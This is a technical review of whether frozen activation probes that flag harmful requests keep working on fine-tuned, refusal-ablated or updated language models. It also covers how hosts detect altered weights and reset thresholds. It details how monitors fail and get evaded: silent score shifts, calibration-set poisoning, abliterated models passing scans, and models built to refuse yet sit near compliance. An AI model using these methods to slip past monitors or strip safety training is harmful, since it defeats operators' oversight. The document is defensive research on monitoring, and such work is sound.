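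The project doesn't show that a probe still works after refusal ablation, because the probe was never run on the ablated model. The probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to how it would perform on live traffic. The training and test prompts came from the same two collections, where wording alone may be enough to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A language model scored the results, and nobody checked its scores against human labels.

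A host could still use the arrangement for any altered model, since changing the served model cannot affect a monitor that reads a different model. But the host has to keep the original model in memory and run every request through it, which loses most of the compute savings that make probes attractive. A separate text classifier needs similar compute and is just as independent of the edit, so the host should test both on the same requests before choosing.

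## Reusing a monitor after fine-tuning on harmful examples

A host can't use geometry to estimate how much worse a monitor will perform after harmful fine-tuning, as it can for refusal ablation. The training changes the weights in whatever way makes compliant answers to harmful requests more likely, so the host has to run the monitor on the fine-tuned copy to find out how well it still works. In the experiments so far, frozen probes usually still rank harmful requests above harmless ones, but many fail at their original threshold.

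### Early tests on Llama 2 and Latent Guard

Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, fine-tuned two copies of the chat model Llama 2 7B on ten examples each. One copy's examples showed the assistant complying with harmful requests, while the other's gave the assistant a new identity that obeys every instruction. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5, and the average rose from about 1 to about 4.5 for both copies.

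Leong and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for each layer of the original model, at the last token before the answer. They used half of a set of 110 harmful requests they wrote and 110 harmless instructions from Alpaca. They then tested these directions as frozen probes on the other half and on requests from two other collections.

In the original model, the probes separated harmful and harmless requests well from about layer 14 of 32 to the last layer. In the copy trained on harmful requests, they still worked at layer 14 but did much worse above layer 19. In the copy with the new identity, they did about as well as in the original at every layer. Leong and colleagues therefore proposed using probes at layers 14 to 16 to detect harmful requests in fine-tuned copies, without a separate classifier.

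They also found that, in the original model, information about harmful words reaches the last token at around layer 14, and later layers turn it into a signal to refuse. In the copy trained on harmful requests, the multilayer perceptrons in layers 18 to 23 contributed less to producing words such as "Sorry". A last-token probe above layer 19 may therefore have relied partly on the refusal signal, which this kind of training weakens.

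The evidence comes from one model. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources, so wording alone may have separated many of them, and Leong and colleagues did not compare the probes with a text-only classifier.

They concluded that the new identity moved activations perpendicular to the harm direction, because it moved those of harmful and harmless requests about equally far. This inference also needs more support, since equal distances don't show which way the activations moved. If the activations had all moved by the same amount along the harm direction, every probe score would have shifted equally, which could defeat a monitor with a fixed threshold.

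In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues tested Latent Guard, a detector they built that flags requests with positive harm scores. They fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers, and the models began to answer harmful requests that were not in the training data. The harm scores of these requests hardly changed, so the researchers concluded that Latent Guard would still catch them.

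This test included only harmful requests. If training had also raised the scores of harmless requests above zero, Latent Guard would have flagged those too, and the published result would be the same. The paper doesn't specify whether the average activations that define the harm score came from the original model or the fine-tuned one. If they came from the fine-tuned one, the test used a refitted detector.

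A stable score is useful only if the detector worked on the original model. Latent Guard on the unaltered Qwen2 caught 20% to 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category, in a set that OpenAI published for testing moderation systems. After Zhao and colleagues added a few harmful examples from the category being tested, it caught 83% to 95%. They don't report how many harmless texts the improved version flagged.

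The refusal signal also partly survived the training. Zhao and colleagues measured the difference in activations at the last marker token between harmless requests and harmful ones that the fine-tuned model now answered. The model often refused other harmless requests when they added this difference to its activations, though slightly less often after training on more examples. Harmful fine-tuning can therefore leave a refusal direction in the activations even when the model no longer refuses, whereas complete ablation removes every component along that direction.

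### Six models and up to 100 harmful examples

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues ran a much larger test and also measured the monitor's accuracy at its original threshold. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 14 billion weights on 5 to 100 harmful examples. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 8B, Qwen2.5 14B, Yi 1.5 9B and two sizes of OLMo 2. With 100 examples, each model went from refusing at least 91% of harmful requests to refusing at most 6%.

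Lee and colleagues fitted logistic regression monitors to the last token's activations at four depths in the original model, from 30% to 75% of the way through its layers. They then applied these monitors unchanged to the fine-tuned copies. They used 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, all from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of requests with answers rated for safety. A prompt counted as harmful if answers to it were rated unsafe. They avoided the usual pairing of AdvBench with Alpaca because word counts alone separate those two datasets with an AUROC of 0.992.

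On Llama, AUROC stayed between 0.892 and 0.997 after fine-tuning on 5, 10, 25 and 100 harmful examples. Lee and colleagues then tested all six models after training on 100 examples, with three training runs per model and four depths per run, for a total of 72 tests.

| Measure after 100 harmful examples | Result over 72 tests |
|---|---|
| AUROC of the frozen probe | 0.750 to 0.995 |
| Accuracy at the original threshold | 0.500 to 0.950 |
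| Tests with an accuracy of 0.60 or less | 49 of 72 |

Half of the prompts were harmful, so a monitor that flagged every prompt, or none, would have an accuracy of 0.50. In about two thirds of the tests, the monitor's accuracy was little better than this, although its AUROC was usually high.

Monitors within this AUROC range also differ greatly in how many harmful requests they catch. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests form bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.995 means catching about 91% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate, while 0.750 means catching less than 10%. In the worst tests, then, adjusting the threshold would not have produced a useful monitor at that false positive rate.

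To find out whether score shifts explained the loss of accuracy, Lee and colleagues measured how far the average score had moved between the original and the fine-tuned model, in standard deviations of the original scores. Across the 72 tests, the monitor was generally less accurate at the original threshold when the scores had moved further (rank correlation −0.80). The tests are not independent, since they share six models and one set of prompts, but the relationship is strong.

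The correlation uses only the size of the movement, not its direction, so it doesn't show whether the monitors missed attacks or raised false alarms. Lee and colleagues also measured accuracy on four of the models, using 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. On this set, a monitor that never flags anything scores 0.33 and one that flags everything scores 0.67. At the original threshold, accuracy fell as low as 0.33 to 0.35 on all four models because the monitors flagged almost nothing and missed nearly all the harmful requests.

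### How a score shift defeats the threshold

Suppose a monitor's scores on the original model form two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless requests average −2, harmful ones average +2, and the threshold is 0. Now suppose fine-tuning moves every score by the same amount.

| Shift in all scores | Harmful average | Harmless average | AUROC | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Accuracy |
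|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.998 | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| −1 | 1 | −3 | 0.998 | 84% | 0.1% | 92% |
| −2 | 0 | −4 | 0.998 | 50% | under 0.01% | 75% |
| −3 | −1 | −5 | 0.998 | 16% | under 0.01% | 58% |
| +3 | 5 | 1 | 0.998 | over 99.99% | 84% | 58% |

After a shift of −3, the average harmful request scores −1, one standard deviation below the threshold, so the monitor catches only 16% of harmful requests. AUROC is still 0.998 because the ranking hasn't changed.

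Shifts of −3 and +3 both lower accuracy to 58%, but the +3 shift is easier for the host to notice, because the monitor flags 84% of harmless requests and users will soon complain. After a shift of −3, the monitor flags almost no harmless requests and few harmful ones, which looks much like a period without attacks. To tell whether the monitor is missing attacks or there are none, the host has to send known harmful requests through the fine-tuned copy and count how many the monitor flags.

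In this example, lowering the threshold to −3 fully restores the original performance. Lee and colleagues recovered part of the lost accuracy by resetting the threshold using only harmless prompts.

A uniform shift can't fully explain their results, because it would have left AUROC unchanged in every test. In some of the models, harmful and harmless scores must also have moved closer together or spread out. The copy of Llama 2 that Leong and colleagues trained on harmful requests fits this, since its activations moved further for harmful requests than for harmless ones. For instance, if harmful scores fall by 4 and harmless scores by 2, the averages in the example become −2 for harmful requests and −4 for harmless ones. AUROC then falls to 0.92, and the monitor catches 2% of harmful requests at the original threshold.

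### What the surviving signal consists of

A monitor's high AUROC on a fine-tuned model could come from the words of the prompts, safety training that the fine-tuning left intact, or what the model learned in pretraining. Lee and colleagues ran controls for each possibility.

A text-only classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.834 to 0.846 on the same prompts. The frozen probe did better in 67 of the 72 tests, but the comparison favours it because Lee and colleagues fitted it on the original model's activations for the same 400 prompts they later tested it on. They tested the word classifier only on prompts left out of its training. This difference may be why the probe had a higher AUROC on some fine-tuned copies of Llama than new probes had on unseen prompts in the original model (0.958 to 0.973).

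A repeat of the test on Llama used separate prompts for fitting and testing, and none from the pool used for the harmful fine-tuning. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, so its lowest score was only 0.011 above the word-count classifier's 0.813. At the original threshold, the probe's accuracy averaged 0.602 and ranged from 0.500 to 0.848, so the threshold also fails on new prompts.

For the control on pretraining, Lee and colleagues used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and the two OLMo 2 models, none of which had received safety training. They gave each base model the same tokens as its chat version, including the chat template, and fitted a new probe on it.

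| Model | AUROC on the base model | AUROC on the original chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.915–0.944 | 0.958–0.972 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.907–0.944 | 0.946–0.976 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.931–0.943 | 0.961–0.972 |

At every depth, the chat models had higher AUROCs than their base models, but only by 0.026 to 0.043. Under the bell-curve formula for AUROC, class separation in the base models was about four fifths of that in their chat versions. Every base model beat the word classifier's AUROC by at least 0.061.

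Lee and colleagues conclude that the separation that survives harmful fine-tuning comes from the pretrained model. The control makes this likely because it shows that a model can separate these prompts without safety training. But each probe was newly trained, so the control doesn't show that the frozen probe relies on the same direction in the base model as in the fine-tuned copy. Applying one probe to all three versions of the model would test that.

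A host also cannot tell from a high probe score whether a customer's copy of a model still refuses harmful requests, because a probe can reach an AUROC of 0.94 even on a base model with no refusal training.

### Where refusal is lost while recognition remains

To find out at which layer the fine-tuned models lose their refusals, Lee and colleagues ran the original and the fine-tuned model side by side on the same tokens. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's for every token of the request and the answer. The fine-tuned model's remaining layers then computed the output. If the model refuses after this replacement, those remaining layers can still turn the original's activations into a refusal.

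The effect appeared abruptly with depth. When Llama was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, replacing the activations at layer 12 led to refusals of 0% to 5% of harmful requests, depending on the training run. Replacing them at layer 15 led to refusals of 77% to 91%, close to the original model's rate. Refusals returned about halfway through the layers in both OLMo 2 models, Tulu and Llama, about 65% of the way through in Qwen2.5, and about 80% in Yi.

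To test whether these refusals were a side effect of inserting foreign activations, Lee and colleagues inserted the original model's activations from a different request. At layer 18 of Llama, the refusal rate was 90% to 95% with activations from the same request, 47% to 55% with those from another harmful request, and 0% to 7% with those from a harmless one. So the effect depends on the activations coming from a harmful request, and partly on their coming from the same request.

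Llama's frozen probes still ranked requests well at all four layers they read (9, 14, 19 and 24), which lie on both sides of this transition. The fine-tuned model therefore seems to distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally without producing the activations that its upper layers need to refuse. Because the replacement swaps all of a layer's activations at once, it can't show which part of them is missing.

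In three models, Lee and colleagues compared activations before and after fine-tuning, found the single direction that accounts for most of the difference, and restored only the part of the activations along that direction.

| Model | Refusals with all activations restored | Refusals with one direction restored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90–95% | 0–35% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 85% | 17% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 93–100% | 82–100% |

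After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the loss of refusal in OLMo 2 13B lies almost entirely along one direction, as it does after refusal ablation, but in Llama and Yi it is spread over more directions. A host can't assume that a monitor that works on a refusal-ablated copy of Llama will also work on a copy fine-tuned on harmful examples, because the two changes affect different parts of the activations.

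Leong and colleagues' probes failed in the upper layers of Llama 2, while Lee and colleagues' probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.892 three quarters of the way through Llama 3.1's layers. The two teams used different models, training examples and fitting methods, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Both results are compatible with monitoring the middle layers, but neither shows that it is safe to keep the old threshold there.

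### How ordinary fine-tuning compares

Harmless training data can also worsen a monitor's ranking. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes on the last token in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then applied them to copies of the models that had been either quantised or fine-tuned on ordinary material, such as general instructions and examples of refusals. The AUROC of the harm probes fell by at least 0.05 in 36% of 630 tests.

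That figure understates the effect of fine-tuning, because a third of the tests used copies that were only quantised. Across all of Duan's probe types, quantisation alone caused a fall of this size in only 16 of 840 tests. Even if all 16 involved harm probes, half of the tests on fine-tuned copies must have shown such a fall. Probes refitted on the altered models recovered most of the loss, so the distinction was usually still present in the model, but the frozen probe no longer detected it well.

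Tsatsos found much smaller losses after distillation and instruction tuning. Tsatsos's probes averaged activations over the last eight tokens of a bare prompt, while Duan's probes and those of Lee and colleagues read a single token at the end of the chat template. The decision to refuse forms at that token, and Duan's training data included refusals, so the choice of token may explain part of the difference. Nobody has yet tested both methods on the same harmfully fine-tuned models.

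Ordinary updates can also shift scores in the opposite direction from the one Lee and colleagues found. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it while replacing the model with a public successor. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any test, so a host monitoring only AUROC would have missed these changes.

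After an ordinary update, the monitor may flag far too many harmless requests, and after harmful fine-tuning it may miss most attacks. A host that doesn't know what a customer trained on therefore can't correct the threshold by a standard amount, or even know in advance whether to raise or lower it.

Harmful fine-tuning can also rotate the harm direction a long way. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning of five code-writing models reduced the probability that an answer opens with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. Directions related to harmfulness rotated by 54° on average, compared with 20° under a training method designed to preserve refusals. This weakens any general claim that harmful fine-tuning leaves the representation of harm almost unchanged. As with Gemma 3, though, the angle alone doesn't show how much accuracy a frozen probe would lose.

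If harmful fine-tuning changed different models in the same way, a host could fit a probe on one fine-tuned copy and reuse it on others. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) tests something close to this on models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to bad behaviour on unrelated tasks. Probes for harmful behaviour trained on one such model did better than chance on another in all 30 ordered pairs. Within a single model, they reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.95. The shared signal might help a host that examines many such copies, but these probes detect harmful behaviour by the model, so a monitor for incoming requests needs its own test. Beating chance is also far short of what a monitor needs at a 1% false positive rate.

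## Finding out whether a model's safety training has been altered

A frozen probe produces a score for any activation vector of the right length, even one from a model it was not built for. An operator can't tell from the score whether someone has changed the weights, and therefore needs a separate check on the model itself, at least to know when to retest the monitor.

### Comparing files and weights

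The check is simplest when the operator has the original weights. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single bit of the file almost certainly changes the code. If the served file has the same hash as the original, the weights are the ones the monitor was built on.

A different hash is less informative than a matching one. Messenger points out that hashes also change after legitimate operations such as quantisation or conversion to another file format. A host that quantises its own models can avoid this problem by checking the original file's hash first, then recording the hash of the quantised file.

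If the two copies are in the same format, the operator can subtract one set of weights from the other. The difference often shows how the weights were changed. Refusal ablation removes only what each matrix writes along the refusal direction, so every column of the difference is a multiple of that direction. Finding the same direction in dozens of matrices would be strong evidence of ablation. A rank-16 LoRA fine-tune leaves a difference in each matrix whose columns are all combinations of at most 16 directions. But a harmless LoRA fine-tune leaves the same kind of difference, so the comparison shows whether the weights changed, but not how the change affected the model's behaviour or the monitor.

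### Scanning the activations

Messenger's tool, AMS (Activation-based Model Scanner), needs only a model's activations for its basic check. Its prompt pairs cover three concepts: harmful content, attempts to override the model's instructions, and requests the model should refuse. For each concept, it scores the prompts along their difference-in-means direction and measures

separation = (mean score of harmful prompts − mean score of harmless prompts) / standard deviation within the groups

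at whichever layer between 40% and 80% of the model's depth gives the largest value. The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre GPU.

Tier 1 uses only the separation. A model passes above 3.5, receives a warning between 2.0 and 3.5, and is rated critical below 2.0. Tier 2 compares the model with a stored record of the original. The model fails if the cosine between the two directions is below 0.8 or the separation has changed by more than 20%.

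Messenger scanned 14 models: seven instruction-tuned, two base, two abliterated and three that their publishers had fine-tuned to be uncensored. Each model also received 20 harmful requests. Messenger sorts the modifications into four classes, with these results for the harmful-content prompts:

| Class of modification | Example | Separation | Cosine with reference direction | Compliance with harmful requests |
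|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training missing or removed | Dolphin 2.9 (Llama 3 8B) | 1.32 | 0.38 | 95% |
| Ablation that shrinks the separation and rotates the direction | Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 3.33 (original 5.67) | 0.55 | 93% |
| Ablation that mainly rotates the direction | Gemma 2 9B, abliterated | 4.54 (original 4.66) | 0.83 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning that leaves both intact | DarkIdol 1.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.45 (original 5.67) | Described as preserved | 97% |

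The compliance figures are rough because Messenger identified refusals by matching stock phrases. By this measure, even the unaltered Llama 3.1 8B complied with 57% of the requests.

The two abliterated models differ because their publishers made different edits. Gemma 2 normalises each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. The publisher of the Gemma copy reported that the standard edit worked less well with this design and used a variant. A host therefore can't tell from the label "abliterated" how the edit affected a model's activations.

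Messenger had chosen the Tier 1 thresholds on the same 14 models, so he also reset them 14 times, each time leaving out one model and then classifying it. This gave the expected category for 10 of the 14. Two of the four mismatches are arguably not errors. Mistral 7B Instruct was classified as critical despite its ordinary label, but it also complied with 95% of the harmful requests, and the abliterated Llama was classified as critical when Messenger had expected a warning. The serious errors are the abliterated Gemma and DarkIdol, which both passed. Scanning more layers didn't catch either one, because at every layer tested DarkIdol's separation was at least 4.01 and the abliterated Gemma's was nearly the same as the original's.

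The measurements are also imprecise because there are only 16 pairs per concept. The 95% intervals had a median width of 3.4, about as large as the pass mark of 3.5. Messenger recommends judging models by the lower end of the interval, but then only two of the seven instruction-tuned models would still pass.

A pass doesn't even show that a model has had safety training. In Messenger's full results, the base version of Gemma 2 9B scored 5.29, higher than the chat version. A model with a low score may still recognise harm. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.69, or an AUROC of about 0.7 if the scores form bell curves, yet Lee and colleagues fitted probes on the same model that reached at least 0.915, though with different prompts and many more of them. A failed scan is therefore a reason to test the monitor, not proof that it has stopped working.

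These results are much more mixed than Google's post announcing the tool, *Introducing AMS* (2026), implies. The post says the separation collapses when someone removes safety training, and suggests using the scan to block unsafe models automatically. Messenger's paper instead advises operators not to rely on the scan alone and to test the answers of any model that passes.

### Whether a comparison with the original does better

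Messenger credits Tier 2 with catching the abliterated Gemma, but that result depends on the layer. At the layer used for the comparison, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, both within the stated limits. The cosine fell below 0.8 only at other layers, to a minimum of 0.70. Tier 2 also failed to detect DarkIdol. Messenger suspects that DarkIdol's training mainly affected how the last layers turn activations into words, but did not verify this.

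The false-alarm rate of Tier 2 is unknown, because Messenger ran no harmless fine-tunes through it. Rotations measured elsewhere suggest it could be high. Ordinary instruction tuning rotated the harm direction by more than 37° (a cosine below 0.8) in two of Llorente-Saguer's small models, while six of the seven abliterated copies had rotated by 26° or less. Llorente-Saguer read the activations differently from AMS, so the angles aren't directly comparable, but a fixed limit could easily fail a harmless fine-tune and pass an abliterated model.

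Neither tier detects a uniform score shift either. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector c to the activations of every prompt, harmful or harmless. The difference in means and the spread don't change, so the direction and the separation stay the same. But a frozen probe's scores all move by w·c, which may make its threshold useless, so an operator who gets a clean scan still has to check the threshold.

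The opposite mismatch is also possible. DarkIdol complies with nearly everything, but its activations still separate harmful from harmless prompts about as well as the original model's. A harm probe may still work well on it, so missing this alteration would matter little to an operator who uses the probe to catch harmful requests, but it would matter a lot to one who relies on the model to refuse them.

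Unlike a hash, the scan lets an operator compare a quantised copy of a model with a record of the full-precision original, because quantisation changed the separation by at most 4.4% in a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Models that refuse but are close to complying

DarkIdol behaves badly even though its internal state looks intact. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built models with the opposite mismatch, which refuse harmful requests as reliably as the originals but have internal states resembling a harmful model's. They trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B to keep their normal answers while moving their middle-layer activations towards those of an openly harmful version. A small change to those activations then makes the copies comply with harmful requests.

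Ordinary tests didn't reveal the change. The altered copies answered direct harmful requests no more often than the originals did. On 15 simple jailbreak prompts, the altered copies answered more than the originals for some models and fewer for others. A frozen probe that distinguished refusals from compliant answers had an AUROC of about 1.0 on both versions of every model.

Jiang and colleagues then intervened on the models in three ways. They searched for small changes to the middle-layer activations that would produce a harmful answer, pushed the activations along a fixed harmful direction, and counted how many steps of harmful fine-tuning it took to reach 80% compliance. Each cell gives the original model's result first and the altered copy's second.

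| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with direct harmful requests | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Complied after an optimised change to activations | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Complied after a push along the harmful direction | 0% / 96% | 8% / 83% | 17% / 88% |
| Fine-tuning steps to 80% compliance | 10 / 5 | 17 / 5 | 25 / 5 |

Random changes of the same size as the optimised ones produced compliance in at most 12% of cases, so the altered copies are sensitive to particular directions and not merely fragile. Text prompts can also exploit this weakness. On Llama, an automated search for a nonsense string to append to the prompt succeeded on 52% of 25 requests for the altered copy and 16% for the original.

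The frozen probe read the tokens of the answer, where the altered copies' refusals looked like normal refusals, so its failure doesn't rule out detecting the alteration elsewhere. At the last token of a harmful request, in the middle layers, the copies' activations lay 98% to 99% of the way from the original model's average to the harmful model's. An operator with the original could have noticed so large a shift by running the same prompts through it and the altered copy, but would have needed a harmful model for comparison to recognise the shift as a move towards harm. Jiang and colleagues didn't test such a detector, or a probe that classifies requests.

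The researchers built these models to prove that such models can exist, and don't claim that ordinary training produces them. When they tried similar interventions on four publicly released models with safety training, none had a comparable weakness. Only Qwen2.5 7B showed even a modest effect, complying with 16 of 60 harmful requests after a targeted push and 8 after a random one.

### What the shape of a weight update reveals

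Lee and colleagues tested whether the weight changes from fine-tuning on harmful examples could predict when their method for repairing the model would fail. A rank-k LoRA update is a sum of k pieces, each acting along one direction, and the repair deletes the two largest. This restored refusal rates to between 76% and 100% in four models after short fine-tunes that changed only the attention matrices. On Llama 3.1 8B, the repair often failed after longer training or when the fine-tuning changed more matrices.

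Their detector measures how evenly an update is spread over its pieces:

score = (Σ sⱼ²)² / (k · Σ sⱼ⁴)

where sⱼ is the size of piece j. An update with 16 equal pieces scores 1, and one with a single piece that outweighs all the others scores about 0.06. Lee and colleagues averaged this over the attention matrices and calibrated the detector on 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama. With a false-positive budget of 5%, the threshold was 0.546, which flagged three of the 75.

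The repair failed on 14 of the 26 harmful fine-tunes that had removed the model's refusals, and the detector flagged three of the 14. All three came from an attacker who had spread the update over many directions to defeat the repair. The detector missed the other 11, which scored between 0.30 and 0.37, well within the range of harmless fine-tunes. Ten of these were ordinary harmful fine-tunes, and one was a different attack on the repair.

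The result of 3 in 14 comes from a test of predicting failed repairs, so it isn't a detection rate for altered models. The 75 harmless fine-tunes were also altered models, and subtracting the original weights would have identified all of them. But other figures from the same study suggest that the score can't identify harmful training either. In short fine-tunes on 100 examples, updates from entirely harmless data scored 0.23 to 0.25 and those from entirely harmful data scored 0.21 to 0.22. A detector that flags high scores would need the harmful updates to score higher, but they scored slightly lower.

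Other researchers report much better results for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular word or phrase sets off. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of harmless and backdoored updates on three small models, with the backdoored ones concentrated in fewer directions. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports perfect separation using little more than the size of the update. Both results come from the researchers' own collections of fine-tunes, and the size of an update depends on how long someone trains. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the average size of a harmful update more than tripled between one and eight passes through the data, so a threshold on size may flag a customer just for training longer. Adding a backdoor also differs from removing refusals, so a detector built for one has to be tested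 separately on the other.

### What each check requires

| Check | From the original model | From the model under examination |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | A trusted hash | The file |
| Weight comparison | All the weights | All the weights, in the same format |
| Shape of the update | All the weights, unless the update is a separate LoRA file | The weights or the LoRA file |
| AMS, Tier 1 | Nothing | Activations for 96 prompts |
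| AMS, Tier 2 | A stored record of about 50 kilobytes | Activations for the same prompts |
| Pushing the activations | Access to the model, as a baseline | The ability to change activations and judge the answers |

A fine-tuning service has access to everything in the table and already knows that the weights changed, so it can go straight to testing the monitor. A host that receives a model from a stranger can use a hash or Tier 2 only if it knows which original to compare with. Otherwise, it can use only Tier 1, tests of the model's answers, and, if it has the resources, interventions on the activations.

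## Resetting the threshold or fitting the monitor again

A host that knows someone has changed a model's weights can keep the probe and its threshold, keep the probe but choose a new threshold (recalibration), or refit the probe on the changed model's activations. Each option takes more work than the one before it. Which one is enough depends on how the change affected the probe's scores.

| Option | What the host needs | Score shift | Rotation | Lost separation |
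|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep probe and threshold | Test requests, harmful and harmless | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Recalibrate | The same, plus harmless requests for setting the threshold | Fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Refit | The same, plus labelled requests of both kinds for fitting | Fixed | Fixed | Not fixed |

Rotation here means that the harm direction has moved so far that the old probe ranks requests poorly, but a new probe would rank them well. Lost separation means that a new probe of the same kind would also rank them poorly. In that case, the host has to read the activations differently, for example at another layer, or use a monitor that doesn't depend on them.

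### What a new threshold can recover

Suppose fine-tuning has lowered every score by 3, as in the earlier example. Harmless requests now average −5 and harmful ones −1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the old threshold of 0 catches only 16% of harmful requests. To recalibrate, the host runs harmless requests through the altered model and puts the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores:

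new threshold = −5 + 2.33 × 1 = −2.67

The average harmful request scores 1.67 standard deviations above the threshold, so the monitor catches about 95% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate.

Now suppose the harmful scores fell further, to an average of −3.5, while the harmless ones still average −5.

| | Harmless average | Harmful average | AUROC | Caught at old threshold (0) | Caught at new threshold (−2.67) |
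|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score shift only | −5 | −1 | 0.998 | 16% | 95% |
| Shift and weaker separation | −5 | −3.5 | 0.86 | 0.02% | 20% |

At this false positive rate, the monitor misses four out of five harmful requests, even though its AUROC is 0.86. Any threshold that caught more of them would also raise more false alarms.

The harmless scores are identical in both rows, so a host that recalibrates on harmless requests alone gets the same threshold and the same false positive rate either way. To tell whether recalibrating has repaired the monitor, the host also has to test it on known harmful requests. A few are enough to detect a difference this large. Out of 30, the monitor would catch about 29 in the first row and 6 in the second.

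### Recalibration after harmful fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues recalibrated their frozen probes on four of the models they had fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. They split 200 harmless prompts in half, set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of one half, and tested the probe on the other half and 200 harmful prompts. Accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.97. For three of the models, the table shows the range over three training runs, by the depth of the layer the probe read.

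| Model | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81–0.89 | 0.79–0.87 | 0.69–0.77 | 0.72–0.74 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.96–0.97 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.72–0.75 | 0.63–0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.84–0.94 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.45–0.73 | 0.76–0.83 |

These accuracies are hard to interpret because two thirds of the test prompts were harmful. If the monitor flagged exactly 5% of the harmless prompts, an accuracy of 0.97 means it caught 98% of the harmful ones, 0.81 means 74%, 0.63 means 47% and 0.45 means 20%. Recalibration therefore worked very well in the early layers of OLMo 2 but poorly in its later ones, where the fine-tuning must have damaged the ranking as well as shifted the scores. The worst results came from layer 28 of Qwen2.5, where some runs did worse with the new threshold than with the old one. On Llama, accuracy rose in eight of the 12 combinations of layer and training run and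 fell in the other four.

Lee and colleagues repeated the test on Llama with separate prompts and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful prompts caught and the share of harmless prompts passed. Recalibration raised it from 0.602 to 0.713 on average. The new thresholds flagged 4% to 9% of harmless prompts, so the monitor must have caught only about half of the harmful ones. That is much better than before, but too low for a host that relies on the probe alone.

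They also recalibrated the probe on a copy of Llama fine-tuned on harmless data, and balanced accuracy fell by 0.5 to 6.3 points at all four layers. The original threshold came from fitting the probe to both kinds of prompt, while the new one came from 100 harmless prompts and a fixed target of 5%, so it isn't necessarily better if the scores have hardly changed. A host should test the old threshold before replacing it.

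### Choosing the harmless requests

Recalibration usually has less to correct after ordinary updates. In nine of the tests described earlier, Shire and Kim reset the threshold on harmless prompts and brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Fresh prompts and the stored ones that had set the original threshold worked equally well, so a host that keeps its old calibration prompts needs no new data. A new threshold was enough because AUROC had barely changed in these tests.

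The stored prompts also provide an easy way to detect a change in the false positive rate. Shire and Kim ran them through the updated model and estimated the new rate from the mean and standard deviation of their scores. This check flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and 10% of the others. A check based on the change in AUROC flagged only 2% of the cases in which the rate had shifted that much.

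A reset threshold is only right for traffic similar to the prompts used to set it. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports a test of jailbreak detectors whose thresholds were meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, calibrated on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On prompts from real users, the rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could push the rate to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that too. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought the rate closer to 5%, but the detectors then caught some families of attack much less reliably than others.

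Probes also score harmful requests from different sources differently. For each of four base models, Tsatsos set the threshold so that the probe caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest. At that threshold, the same probe caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Part of the drop may have occurred because the probes were trained on XSTest, since a probe tends to give more extreme scores to prompts it was fitted on. But nobody had altered the models, so a similar drop on a customer's copy need not come from the customer's training.

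These results favour calibrating on the customer's own traffic, but that traffic may contain attacks. With a false-alarm target of 1% and 1,000 harmless requests, the threshold is at about the tenth-highest score. If ten high-scoring harmful requests get into the set, they take the top ten places and raise the threshold so far that nearly every attack gets through. Shire and Kim tested this with the harmful prompts that the probe scored highest. When these made up 1% of the calibration set, the monitor caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. In some tests, 0.5% was enough to lower the catch rate by 10 percentage points.

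A host that calibrates on live traffic therefore has to review the highest-scoring requests first. In a set of 1,000, only the top 50 have much influence on the threshold, and one person could read them in less than an hour.

### How many harmless requests a 1% claim needs

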